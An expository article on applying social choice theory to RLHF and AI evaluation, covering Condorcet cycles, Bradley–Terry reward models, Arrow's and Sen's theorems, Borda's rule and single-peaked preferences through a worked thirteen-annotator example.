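# Aggregating preferences that are not single-peaked in AI training and evaluation

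## Preferences, votes and majority cycles in AI training and evaluation

Preference aggregation means combining several voters' rankings of the same alternatives into one collective result, which may be a winner, a full ranking, a score for each alternative or a lottery over them. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, developed from work on elections and committees. AI developers now face the same task, though they rarely call it voting, when they train language models on the judgements of many workers who disagree, merge the scores of several automatic graders, or rank finished systems on several measurements.

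A *profile* is the list of all voters' rankings of the same alternatives. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into a collective ranking, winner, score or lottery. The most obvious rule takes the alternatives two at a time and lets the majority decide each pair. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that these majorities can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Majority voting then yields no best alternative, and someone has to decide how to resolve the cycle.

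### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, known as post-training. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's choices between possible responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he revised in September 2026, describes RLHF as now just one piece of post-training. The other pieces include imitation of example answers, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and the merging of specialised models into one. Developers still use RLHF for things that are hard to check, such as style and preferences that people find difficult to quantify, and reasonable people disagree about them.

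The procedure starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and it has three steps.

The first is to collect comparisons. An *annotator*, a person whose comparisons of model responses serve as training data, sees a prompt with two or more responses and says which is better. Much later work follows the template of InstructGPT, a model from OpenAI. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time. They split each ranking into pairs, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36.

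The second step fits a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the model assumes

P(an annotator prefers y to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(y)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore does not change the probability. Two responses with equal rewards should split the annotators evenly, while a response one point ahead should win 73% of the time and one two points ahead 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

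That formula does not record who made each choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one common truth. If annotators really do have conflicting preferences, fitting the reward model aggregates those preferences, whether or not anyone intended it.

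In the third step the developer trains the *policy*, the probability distribution over responses that the language model produces for a prompt. The aim is a high reward without straying too far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this step:

maximise (average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised against it without restraint will exploit its errors. In practice β is often small. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, tried 0.01 and 0.05 and got its best results with 0.01.

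When β is small, small differences in reward have a large effect on the policy. With β as written here, the ideal solution given by Halpern and colleagues multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. If β is 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 150. So if the reward model favors one side of a close dispute among annotators, the finished policy may show almost no trace of the dispute.

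### Where votes enter

Annotators are the most literal voters in AI training, and they often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The rate was about the same in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project. Random choices would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or near-ties. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) noted that many comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the responses are similar. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in values, so conflicting values may account for some of the disagreement, but these rates don't measure how much.

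Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues decided the priority for their annotators, telling them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each criterion. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, mention variants of RLHF that optimise for several attributes, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. Each reward model ranks the candidate responses, and somebody must still choose how to combine the rankings, just as they would with rankings from annotators.

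Evaluation has the same structure, with metrics as voters and AI systems as alternatives. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared three older language models on the formal logic questions in HELM MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They ranked the models by accuracy, response time and response length, counting faster and shorter as better. From best to worst, the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by time; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by length. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever model a leaderboard puts first, another model beats it on most of the metrics.

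### Thirteen annotators and a risky question

An invented case with small numbers makes the mechanics easier to follow. A user asks a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous to take together. The question could come from a careful patient or from someone who means harm. The developer has three candidate responses:

- A answers fully.
- B answers partly, with cautions.
- C refuses.

Thirteen annotators rank them.

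| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The six want the user to have the information, so they rank a full answer first, a half answer second and a refusal last. The five prefer the caution of a half answer, followed by a refusal and then a full answer. The last two think a half answer is the worst option, because it tells a reckless user enough to do damage and a careful user too little to stay safe. They rank a refusal first and a full answer second. Each ranking is coherent, even if one disagrees with it.

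The *majority margin* of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x.

| Comparison | For | Against | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 | 3 |
| B over C | 6 + 5 = 11 | 2 | 9 |
| C over A | 5 + 2 = 7 | 6 | 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a circle of majority wins called a *Condorcet cycle*. Nobody in the group holds circular preferences. The cycle appears because each majority is a different set of people. The two annotators who help A beat B prefer C to A.

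The cycle is also fragile. If one of those two changed their ranking from C, A, B to A, C, B, response A would beat C by 7 to 6. Since A already beats B, the cycle would disappear. With margins this thin, replacing one annotator on the panel could create or remove a cycle.

### Why a reward model cannot represent a cycle

A reward model agrees with a majority if it gives a higher score, r, to the response that most annotators prefer. To agree with all three majorities, it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third, so neither more data nor a larger network can make a reward model agree with all three.

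Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is tied, a reward model that agrees with every majority exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The argument just given shows that a cycle rules out such a model. Conversely, if there are no ties or cycles, the majorities put the responses in a single order, and any rewards that decrease down that order agree with every majority.

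They also show that it is enough to look for cycles of three. In a longer cycle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and so on, back to y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, the first three responses form a cycle of three. If y₁ beats y₃ instead, removing y₂ leaves a cycle that is one step shorter. Repeating the argument always ends in a cycle of three.

In the Bradley–Terry model, rewards must put the responses in the right order, and the size of each difference in reward must also match the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other. In the example, the odds for A over B are 8 to 5, or 1.6, and the odds for B over C are 11 to 2, or 5.5. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C at odds of 1.6 × 5.5 = 8.8. About 90% of annotators would then prefer the full answer to the refusal, but only 6 of 13, or 46%, do. The shares can fail to fit even without a cycle. In the variant where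 one annotator changes sides, the majorities form a consistent order, but only 7 of 13 annotators prefer A to C, and the odds still do not multiply.

When the majorities form a cycle, training still finishes without an error and returns three numbers, as it would for any other data. Those numbers contradict at least one of the three majorities, and nobody has decided which one.

Perhaps a reward model's ranking should go against some majorities. C beats A by one vote, while B beats C by nine, and it would be odd to give both results equal weight. But discarding the narrowest win doesn't remove the problem, because doing so is itself an aggregation rule, and other rules weigh the same votes differently.

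### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a majority comparison. There can be at most one, because two of them would have to beat each other. The thirteen annotators' preferences have no Condorcet winner. Without the two annotators who dislike half answers, A would beat each rival by 6 votes to 5 and be the Condorcet winner.

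A Condorcet winner can exist even when the votes contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which three form a majority cycle and the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. A developer can ignore this cycle if they only want the best response, but not if they want a reward for every response, since the three losing responses must also be scored.

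If there is no Condorcet winner, majorities may still rule out some alternatives. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of alternatives whose members each beat everything outside the group. It always exists, and when there is a Condorcet winner, it contains only that alternative. In the running example it contains all three responses. If a fourth response D misread the question and all thirteen annotators ranked it last, the Smith set would still be A, B and C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of a request to summarise the French Revolution. Probably no single summary would beat all the others, but majorities could prefer every member of a group of good ones to everything outside it, and according to the paper any output from that group would do. This is sensible for summaries but harder to accept for the medicines question, where the Smith set contains both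 a full answer and a refusal.

### When the rule decides

Theorists since Condorcet have studied how to choose among alternatives in a majority cycle, as *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) notes. They have proposed many rules but haven't reached a consensus. The choice of rule can change the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, with 23 voters and three alternatives in a majority cycle, three well-known rules each rank a different alternative first.

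Voting rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, discuss a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where one candidate beat both rivals head to head but ranked-choice voting elected someone else. In such a case, the rule's result can be checked against the majority-backed candidate. When there is a cycle, every possible winner loses to some other option, so the majorities alone don't identify a winner.

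In AI training and evaluation, either the annotators' judgements or the choice of aggregation rule may determine the result. Which one does depends partly on the profile, the full set of annotators' rankings. Majority voting among an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if the alternatives can be arranged on a shared axis so that each voter's preference falls steadily on either side of a favourite. It also depends on the conditions the rule must meet, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for ranking three or more alternatives can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions on every profile.

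## What Arrow's theorem says about learning from people who disagree

The five conditions of Arrow's theorem each sound modest, but no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of them. A developer can still use any method that gives up at least one. The theorem is relevant to RLHF because a reward model turns many people's judgements into a single ordering, but some researchers go further than it supports when they conclude that RLHF cannot be democratic, or cannot align a model with everyone.

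### Arrow's five conditions

*Universal domain* requires the rule to return a result for every possible profile. In reward learning, training must therefore produce rewards however the annotators disagree. The developer can't reject a dataset for having cyclic majority preferences.

*Collective ordering* requires the result to be a ranking, possibly with ties. The rule must compare every pair, and if it puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it must put x at least as high as z. A reward model always meets this condition because its outputs are numbers.

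*Weak Pareto* requires the collective ranking to put x strictly above y whenever every voter strictly prefers x to y. A reward model meets this condition if it gives response A a higher reward than response B whenever all annotators prefer A to B.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires the collective order of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders x and y. If annotators change only their opinion of a third response, a reward model that satisfies IIA may change that response's reward, but it must not reverse the order of x and y.

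*Non-dictatorship* rules out a voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else prefers. In RLHF, this means no single annotator may decide the order of every pair of responses. The condition is weak. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, notes that a rule giving all the power to two annotators would satisfy it, though few people would call that rule democratic.

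Maskin (2024) observes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that virtually every ranking rule in use satisfies universal domain, Pareto and non-dictatorship, but very few satisfy IIA. Majority comparison does satisfy IIA, because it ranks each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two. But the thirteen annotators' majorities form a cycle, so it produces no ranking for them. Maskin counts this as a failure of universal domain, though one could equally call it a failure of collective ordering.

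### How the proof works

A standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is *decisive* over x and y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the group of all voters is decisive over every pair. The proof shows that any group of two or more voters that is decisive over every pair contains a smaller group that is too. With finitely many voters, repeating this step leads to a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

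The first step of the proof is to show that a group with power over one pair of alternatives has power over every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in a group G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Now add a third alternative, z, and suppose that the members of G rank x first, y second and z third, while everyone outside G ranks y above both x and z.

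1. The collective ranking puts x above y, by the assumption about G.
2. It puts y above z, by weak Pareto, because everyone does.
3. It therefore puts x above z, by transitivity.

The people outside G could have ordered x and z either way. By IIA, the position of y does not affect the collective order of x and z. So the collective order ranks x above z whenever everyone in G does, which makes G decisive over x and z. A mirror-image argument, with z at the top of G's rankings, makes G decisive over z and y. Repeating the two arguments with other alternatives shows that G is decisive over every pair.

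The thirteen annotators' rankings have the pattern that the shrinking step requires. Six of them rank the responses A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. If a rule meets the first four conditions and makes the first eleven annotators decisive, it must put B above C, because all eleven prefer B to C, and it must also place A somewhere in the ranking.

- If it puts A above C, it sides with the six against the other seven, because only the six prefer A to C. By the spreading argument, the six are then decisive over every pair.
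- If it does not put A above C, then B is above A as well. Only the five prefer B to A, so the five are decisive over every pair.

Either way, a smaller group now has all the decision-making power. The proof splits that group in two, builds another profile with the same pattern, and repeats these steps until one annotator remains.

The proof relies on universal domain whenever it picks a profile, because the rule must produce a result for that profile. If no annotator could rank the half answer last, as the two do, the profile in the shrinking step could not occur. The theorem does not apply to restricted domains such as single-peaked preferences because they exclude profiles the proof needs.

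### Mishra's case against universal alignment

Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF. The voters are the people giving feedback, and the alternatives are stretches of conversation with a model. He concludes that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating all these people equally.

In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank three options 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Option 2 wins if the rule counts only first places. If the rule instead drops option 3, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes, option 1 wins with 55%. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners, but the rules do pick different options.) The majority preferences also form a cycle, since 55% prefer option 1 to option 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1.

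He therefore recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model, and ideally agree on one rule. Two companies could hire annotators with the same preferences and still build differently aligned models if they combined the votes differently.

The second half of his argument uses a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of alternatives that differ only in something private to that person, such as the colour of their own walls. Sen proved that no method of social choice can satisfy both minimal liberalism and Pareto for every profile. The result does not require IIA or a full collective ranking.

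Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, retells Sen's example of two people and a scandalous book. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, would otherwise like to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. If each person decides about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so every option loses to another.

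Mishra adapts the example to a chatbot that could say that a political party is fascist (output 1), that it is not (output 2), or that the matter is complicated (output 3). One annotator ranks these 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. As printed, the example contains no paradox. The private choices he describes put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, and the only unanimous preference is for 3 over 1, so the order 2, 3, 1 is consistent with all of them. Sen's cycle would arise only if the second annotator ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3, which makes no sense for someone who wants to deny that the party is fascist. The mistake doesn't affect Sen's theorem, but it means Mishra has no working example of it in RLHF.

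He concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, that any model trained for it will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and that developers should build models for particular groups instead.

The recommendation to publish the voting rule is sound, but it doesn't need an impossibility theorem. Many rules, including Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs, give every annotator the same weight, and all three fail independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Several rules are defensible and can produce different winners, which is a good reason for a company to say which one it used.

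The claim about every user doesn't follow. Sen's theorem shows that any method will fail on some profile, but not that real users have such a profile, let alone that the failure affects all of them. The paradox also depends on what Stanford calls nosy preferences, which are about what happens to other people. If users cared only about their own conversations, a model could follow each user's wishes in their own conversation without going against anything they all wanted. Nosy preferences matter in AI, since many people don't want a chatbot to give strangers bomb-making instructions. But then the dispute is about whose preferences should count, and a developer may reasonably decide that some requests are not private matters.

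Building models for smaller groups does not solve the problem by itself either, because Arrow's theorem already applies to two voters and Sen's example involves only two people. A narrow model helps if the people it serves agree enough that the preference profiles that cause the problem never occur. The developer has then given up universal domain, a condition missing from Mishra's statement of Arrow's theorem.

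### How RLHF differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it "naive" to infer from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is untenable. They argue that the properties an aggregation method should have depend on the decision being made, and that RLHF is a different kind of decision from an election.

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the supply of possible responses is unlimited, each annotator compares only a few, and the annotators as a group may not resemble the public. RLHF also has to produce a reward function that can score any response to any prompt, including ones that nobody has judged, whereas an election produces a winner or a short list of winners.

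The theorem still applies despite these differences. It needs only three alternatives, so it covers any three of the unlimited possible responses. A reward function ranks those three, as Arrow requires. Sparse comparisons give an aggregation rule less information than full rankings would, which can hardly make Arrow's conditions easier to meet.

Adding structure to the preferences does not necessarily help either. Dai and Fleisig propose representing each text as a list of numerical features and each annotator as a set of weights, so that an annotator's reward for a text is the weighted sum of its features. With one feature, annotators can only rank texts up or down a single scale, so majorities cannot cycle. With two features, three texts that do not lie on a straight line can be ranked in all six possible orders, depending on the weights. Majorities can then cycle, and Arrow's proof applies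 again.

The differences do change which properties a developer should ask for. Dai and Fleisig rewrite several voting conditions for reward models. Their version of unanimity covers people and responses outside the training data. It requires that if everyone in the population values one text above another by more than some margin, the reward model does too. They drop other conditions, such as the requirement that a rule avoid ties, because a reward model doesn't have to pick a winner. They also regard strategic misreporting, the subject of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as less pressing when there are very many alternatives.

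One of their translations seems wrong. They define a reward model's respect for majorities by the average difference in people's rewards, but a minority with strong preferences can outweigh the majority in an average. If ten people prefer y by one point each and three prefer x by five points each, x has the higher average reward.

Their most useful point is that reward learning involves two problems, predicting judgements about new responses and combining judgements that conflict. They say that RLHF researchers have worked almost exclusively on prediction. A reward model could predict unseen comparisons accurately and still combine people's preferences in a way that few of them would accept.

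### When the opinions are only a sample

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies both problems together. It considers a population and a large set of issues, each with several possible outcomes. For a chatbot, an issue could be a prompt and the outcomes its possible responses. The developer sees only a random sample of opinions, each of which is one person's ranking of the outcomes on one issue. The result must still cover every issue, and it must come from a limited set of candidate outputs, because a given language model cannot realise every combination of rankings.

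If each issue has only two outcomes, sampling works well. A majority mechanism picks the candidate output that agrees with the most sampled opinions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its agreement with the whole population falls at most 2ε short of the best available, provided that the sample size is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant and V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of issues on which the candidate outputs include every combination of answers. A more flexible model therefore needs more data, because it can fit chance patterns in a small sample. IIA has no role here because there is no third outcome that could affect the choice between the two.

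Qiu gives the pairwise labels used in training language models as an example of this two-outcome case. This fits the format of the data but leaves out how the pairs are connected. If "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A" are treated as three separate questions for the thirteen annotators, no single question contains a cycle. The majority's three answers still form a cycle together, so no reward model can match all of them.

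Qiu proves a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for three or more outcomes. If every combination of rankings is available as an output, no mechanism can meet three conditions with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. The mechanism must respect unanimous preferences, its order for two outcomes must depend only on the population's preferences between those two, and it must produce an order whenever the population isn't evenly split. Non-dictatorship holds automatically because the mechanism doesn't distinguish between people.

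The proof reduces the sampled problem to Arrow's. It divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs and assumes that everyone within a bloc agrees, so each bloc acts as one voter and no pair of alternatives is tied. As the sample grows, the mechanism's output must converge to a definite ranking, and the mechanism then behaves like one of the rules that Arrow's theorem excludes. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but does not resolve the conflict between the conditions.

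A stronger theorem covers limited outputs and ties the impossibility to a cycle among the outcomes of a single issue, rather than a cycle of majorities or of links between issues. Qiu calls the order "u over v" *privileged* if, whenever an output with v above u is available, the same output with u and v swapped is also available. The impossibility returns if privileged orders form a cycle through three or more outcomes, such as u over v, v over w, and w over u. Such a cycle exists only when the system can put those outcomes in any order without changing anything else.

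Qiu illustrates this with a jury that recommends sentences for several defendants. Two are burglars, and the jury thinks it unfair to punish the smaller theft more harshly than the larger one. Reducing the sentence for the smaller theft never breaks this constraint, but increasing it might, so the arrows for that defendant run in one direction. A third defendant faces an unrelated fraud charge. The jury can rank that person's sentences in any order, and the theorem applies.

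A language model that can learn to rank three responses to a prompt in any order, without changing its other behaviour, is in the same position as the jury with the fraud case. Qiu suggests that a model's habits, such as treating similar cases alike, could restrict the available orders, but does not measure how far they do. Qiu also shows only a partial converse of the theorem. For any pattern of arrows without such a circle, the conditions are compatible for at least one set of outputs with those arrows. Whether they are compatible for every such set is an open question.

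### Choosing which condition to weaken

Since neither more data nor a different kind of output removes the conflict, a developer has to decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up. Conitzer and colleagues argue that, for rules based on rankings, the developer has to give up IIA to avoid dictatorships, oligarchies and vetoers. An oligarchy is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, and a vetoer is a person who can block a collective preference.

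One proposal is to add a separate aggregation step to RLHF, which would make the decision about how to combine conflicting preferences explicit. A jury of annotators, instead of one person, would rank the responses to each prompt. The developer would combine the rankings using a rule it has chosen and announced, then train the reward model on the combined ranking. Another version trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then aggregates the predicted ratings of a representative sample. The first version requires more labour for each prompt, and the second depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

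Without IIA, adding a near-duplicate option can change the winner, which may be a bigger problem for chatbots than for elections. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. Someone then lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. Theorists call such near-duplicates clones, and they are common when a developer samples many responses from one model. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want rules whose results don't change when someone adds a clone, and they note that Borda badly fails this test.

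Maskin defends Borda by questioning IIA. He accepts that IIA prevents spoilers, candidates who take first-place votes from a similar rival and let someone else win. But he thinks it is stricter than it needs to be to do this, because it also prevents a rule from taking into account how strongly people feel.

Suppose 45% of voters rank three options x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. Borda gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Per hundred voters, x gets 245 points and y gets 210. Now suppose the first group moves z to the bottom and ranks the options x, y, z. Nobody has changed their mind about x and y, but y now has 255 points and beats x, which still has 245. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Maskin replies that the position of z carried information, because voters who put z between x and y probably saw a bigger gap between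 x and y.

Maskin argues that people who rank z between x and y probably feel more strongly about the choice between x and y than people who rank z above or below both. He assumes three levels of satisfaction (high, middle and low) and an observer who has no advance reason to expect any option at any particular level. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y runs from high to low. If z is above or below both, the gap covers only part of that distance, so the expected gap is smaller. Numerical ratings would measure strength of feeling more directly, but Maskin doubts that anyone can verify them.

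He therefore replaces IIA with a weaker condition, *modified IIA*. If every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, and ranks the same number of alternatives between them in both, then the collective order of x and y must also be the same in both. Modified IIA still rules out spoilers. Borda is the only rule that satisfies it along with some conditions that nearly all standard rules meet, such as treating all voters alike and all alternatives alike.

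Part of the proof uses a Condorcet cycle. Suppose a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. If the rule put x above y, it would have to treat the other pairs the same way and put y above z and z above x, which is a cycle rather than a ranking. So x and y must tie, even though two thirds of the voters prefer x to y. In any mixture of these three rankings, x therefore finishes above y when more than two thirds of the voters prefer it and below y when fewer do.

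In these mixtures, modified IIA and Arrow's IIA are equivalent, because everyone who prefers y to x ranks z between them and nobody who prefers x to y does. On these rankings, Borda therefore meets every condition of Arrow's theorem except universal domain, while majority rule fails because it produces a cycle. Arrow's impossibility needs other profiles besides those that produce the cycle.

Maskin's theorem assumes a continuum of voters and no ties in individual rankings. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite groups by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the result too much. The other conditions are needed as well. Maskin credits Gabriel Gendler with a non-Borda rule for three alternatives that satisfies all of them except one about merging groups that agree. *Non-Borda elections under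 relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines such rules.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a different weakening of IIA, called Coherent IIA. Combined with five other conditions, it singles out one method for deciding when one candidate defeats another. That method is not Borda, so deciding to weaken IIA does not by itself determine which rule to use.

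Maskin's case for Borda also looks weaker for chatbots than for elections. His observer has no advance knowledge of the alternatives, but a developer decides which responses go into the comparison. If the sampler produces ten versions of a cautious partial answer, many annotators will rank all ten between the full answer and the refusal. Borda would count that gap as a strong preference, even though its size reflects how many versions the sampler produced.

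How often a rule breaks IIA also matters, but Arrow's theorem counts a single bad profile as failure. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures the degree of failure by removing one candidate at a time, running the rule again, and counting how many of the remaining pairs change order. A score of 1 means no removal changes the order of the remaining candidates, and 0 means every removal reverses it. The paper also scores how well the outcome respects majorities.

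Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, Borda consistently scored highest of five rules on both measures. The other four were the single transferable vote and three rules that count only voters' top choices. None of the five was designed to follow majority comparisons, so we can't conclude that Borda beats rules that are. Still, the result shows that a rule can fail IIA in theory and be fairly stable on real ballots. We would need a separate test to learn whether this also holds for annotators comparing near-identical responses.

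### Which methods give up which condition

Any method that combines rankings breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. The table gives typical examples.

| Condition | Methods that give it up |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | Majority comparison restricted to single-peaked preferences; a model for a group that largely agrees |
| Collective ordering | Maximal lotteries, which return probabilities over responses instead of a ranking |
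| Weak Pareto | A ranking that the developer fixes in advance, whatever the annotators prefer |
| IIA | Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs; a reward model that pools all comparisons |
| Non-dictatorship | A single expert or AI grader whose judgement settles every comparison |

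## Single-peaked preferences and other conditions that rule out cycles

If a developer gives up universal domain, majority comparison can meet all the other conditions of Arrow's theorem. It does so when annotators' rankings follow certain patterns that prevent the majorities from forming a cycle. The economist Duncan Black described the best-known of these patterns, single-peaked preferences, in 1948.

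*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of housemates choosing a thermostat setting. Each has a favourite temperature and likes other settings less the further they are from it. They may want very different temperatures, but they all place the options on the same line.

### The definition

An *axis* is an arrangement of the alternatives in a line. A voter's ranking is *single-peaked* on an axis if, of any two alternatives on the same side of the voter's favourite, the voter prefers the one nearer the favourite. A profile is single-peaked if every voter's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis. Any single ranking is single-peaked on the axis that lists the alternatives in that ranking's order, so the condition is restrictive only because the voters must share an axis.

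The definition uses only the order of the options along the axis, and it doesn't restrict how someone ranks two options on opposite sides of their favourite. Someone who likes 20 degrees best may prefer 23 to 19, or 19 to 23.

Elkind and colleagues also describe single-peakedness as the absence of valleys. A ranking has a valley if the voter places some alternative below one alternative to its left and another to its right. With three alternatives, only the middle one can be a valley, and any of the three can be placed in the middle. A profile over three alternatives is therefore single-peaked exactly when some alternative is never ranked last. Conitzer (2014) notes in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that in an election between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate, single-peakedness means that no voter ranks the centrist last.

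With more alternatives, only the two ends of the axis can come last in anyone's ranking, so a profile isn't single-peaked if three different alternatives each come last for somebody. A profile that passes this check may still not be single-peaked.

### Black's theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters are lined up by the position of their favourites on the axis. Black's theorem is that the middle voter's favourite, M, beats every rival.

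More than half of the voters prefer M to any rival on its left. This majority consists of the middle voter and everyone to the right of that voter, whose favourites are all at M or to its right. For each of them, M is either the favourite or lies between the favourite and the rival, so they prefer M. The same argument with left and right swapped applies to rivals on the right of M, so M is the Condorcet winner.

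The majorities also put the remaining alternatives in a consistent order. To see why, suppose three alternatives x, y and z, labeled in their order along the axis, formed a cycle. Then y would have to lose to one of the others.

1. Suppose a majority prefers x to y. For the cycle to close, another majority must prefer z to x.
2. Two majorities of the same group share at least one voter.
3. That voter ranks z first, x second and y last, which is a valley at y. A single-peaked ranking cannot have one.

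If y loses to z instead, the same argument works with x and z swapped. Liu and colleagues showed that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so no cycle is possible.

The majority ranking may differ from every voter's ranking. If three people rank four alternatives as a > b > c > d, b > c > d > a, and c > b > a > d, the majority ranking is b > c > a > d, which none of them holds. Elkind and colleagues show that the majority ranking is still always single-peaked on the shared axis.

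Ties can cause problems when the number of voters is even. Suppose two annotators rank three responses B, A, C and two rank them C, B, A. Everyone prefers B to A, but C ties with both. A reward model cannot represent these results, because it would have to give C the same reward as both A and B while giving B more than A. Using an odd number of annotators avoids this problem.

Choosing the median favourite also gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, provided they are single-peaked on a known axis.

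### Two annotators out of thirteen

For the medicines question, the natural axis runs from the full answer (A) through the half answer (B) to the refusal (C). Six annotators rank the answers A, B, C and five rank them B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked on this axis. The other two annotators rank them C, A, B, which puts the middle option last, so only 11 of the 13 annotators have single-peaked preferences on this axis.

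No other axis fits more annotators. An axis with A in the middle fits eight, and one with C in the middle fits seven. Every response comes last for at least one annotator, so the profile fails the test for three alternatives.

Now suppose the two dissenters still prefer a refusal but consider a half answer second best, so they rank C, B, A.

| Comparison | Original votes | Modified votes |
|---|---|---|
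| A against B | 8 to 5 | 6 to 7 |
| B against C | 11 to 2 | 11 to 2 |
| C against A | 7 to 6 | 7 to 6 |

Six people now rank A first, five rank B first and two rank C first. In the order A, B, C, the seventh of the thirteen favourites is B, so B is the median favourite and the Condorcet winner. The full majority order is B, C, A. The cycle disappeared because two people swapped their second and third choices.

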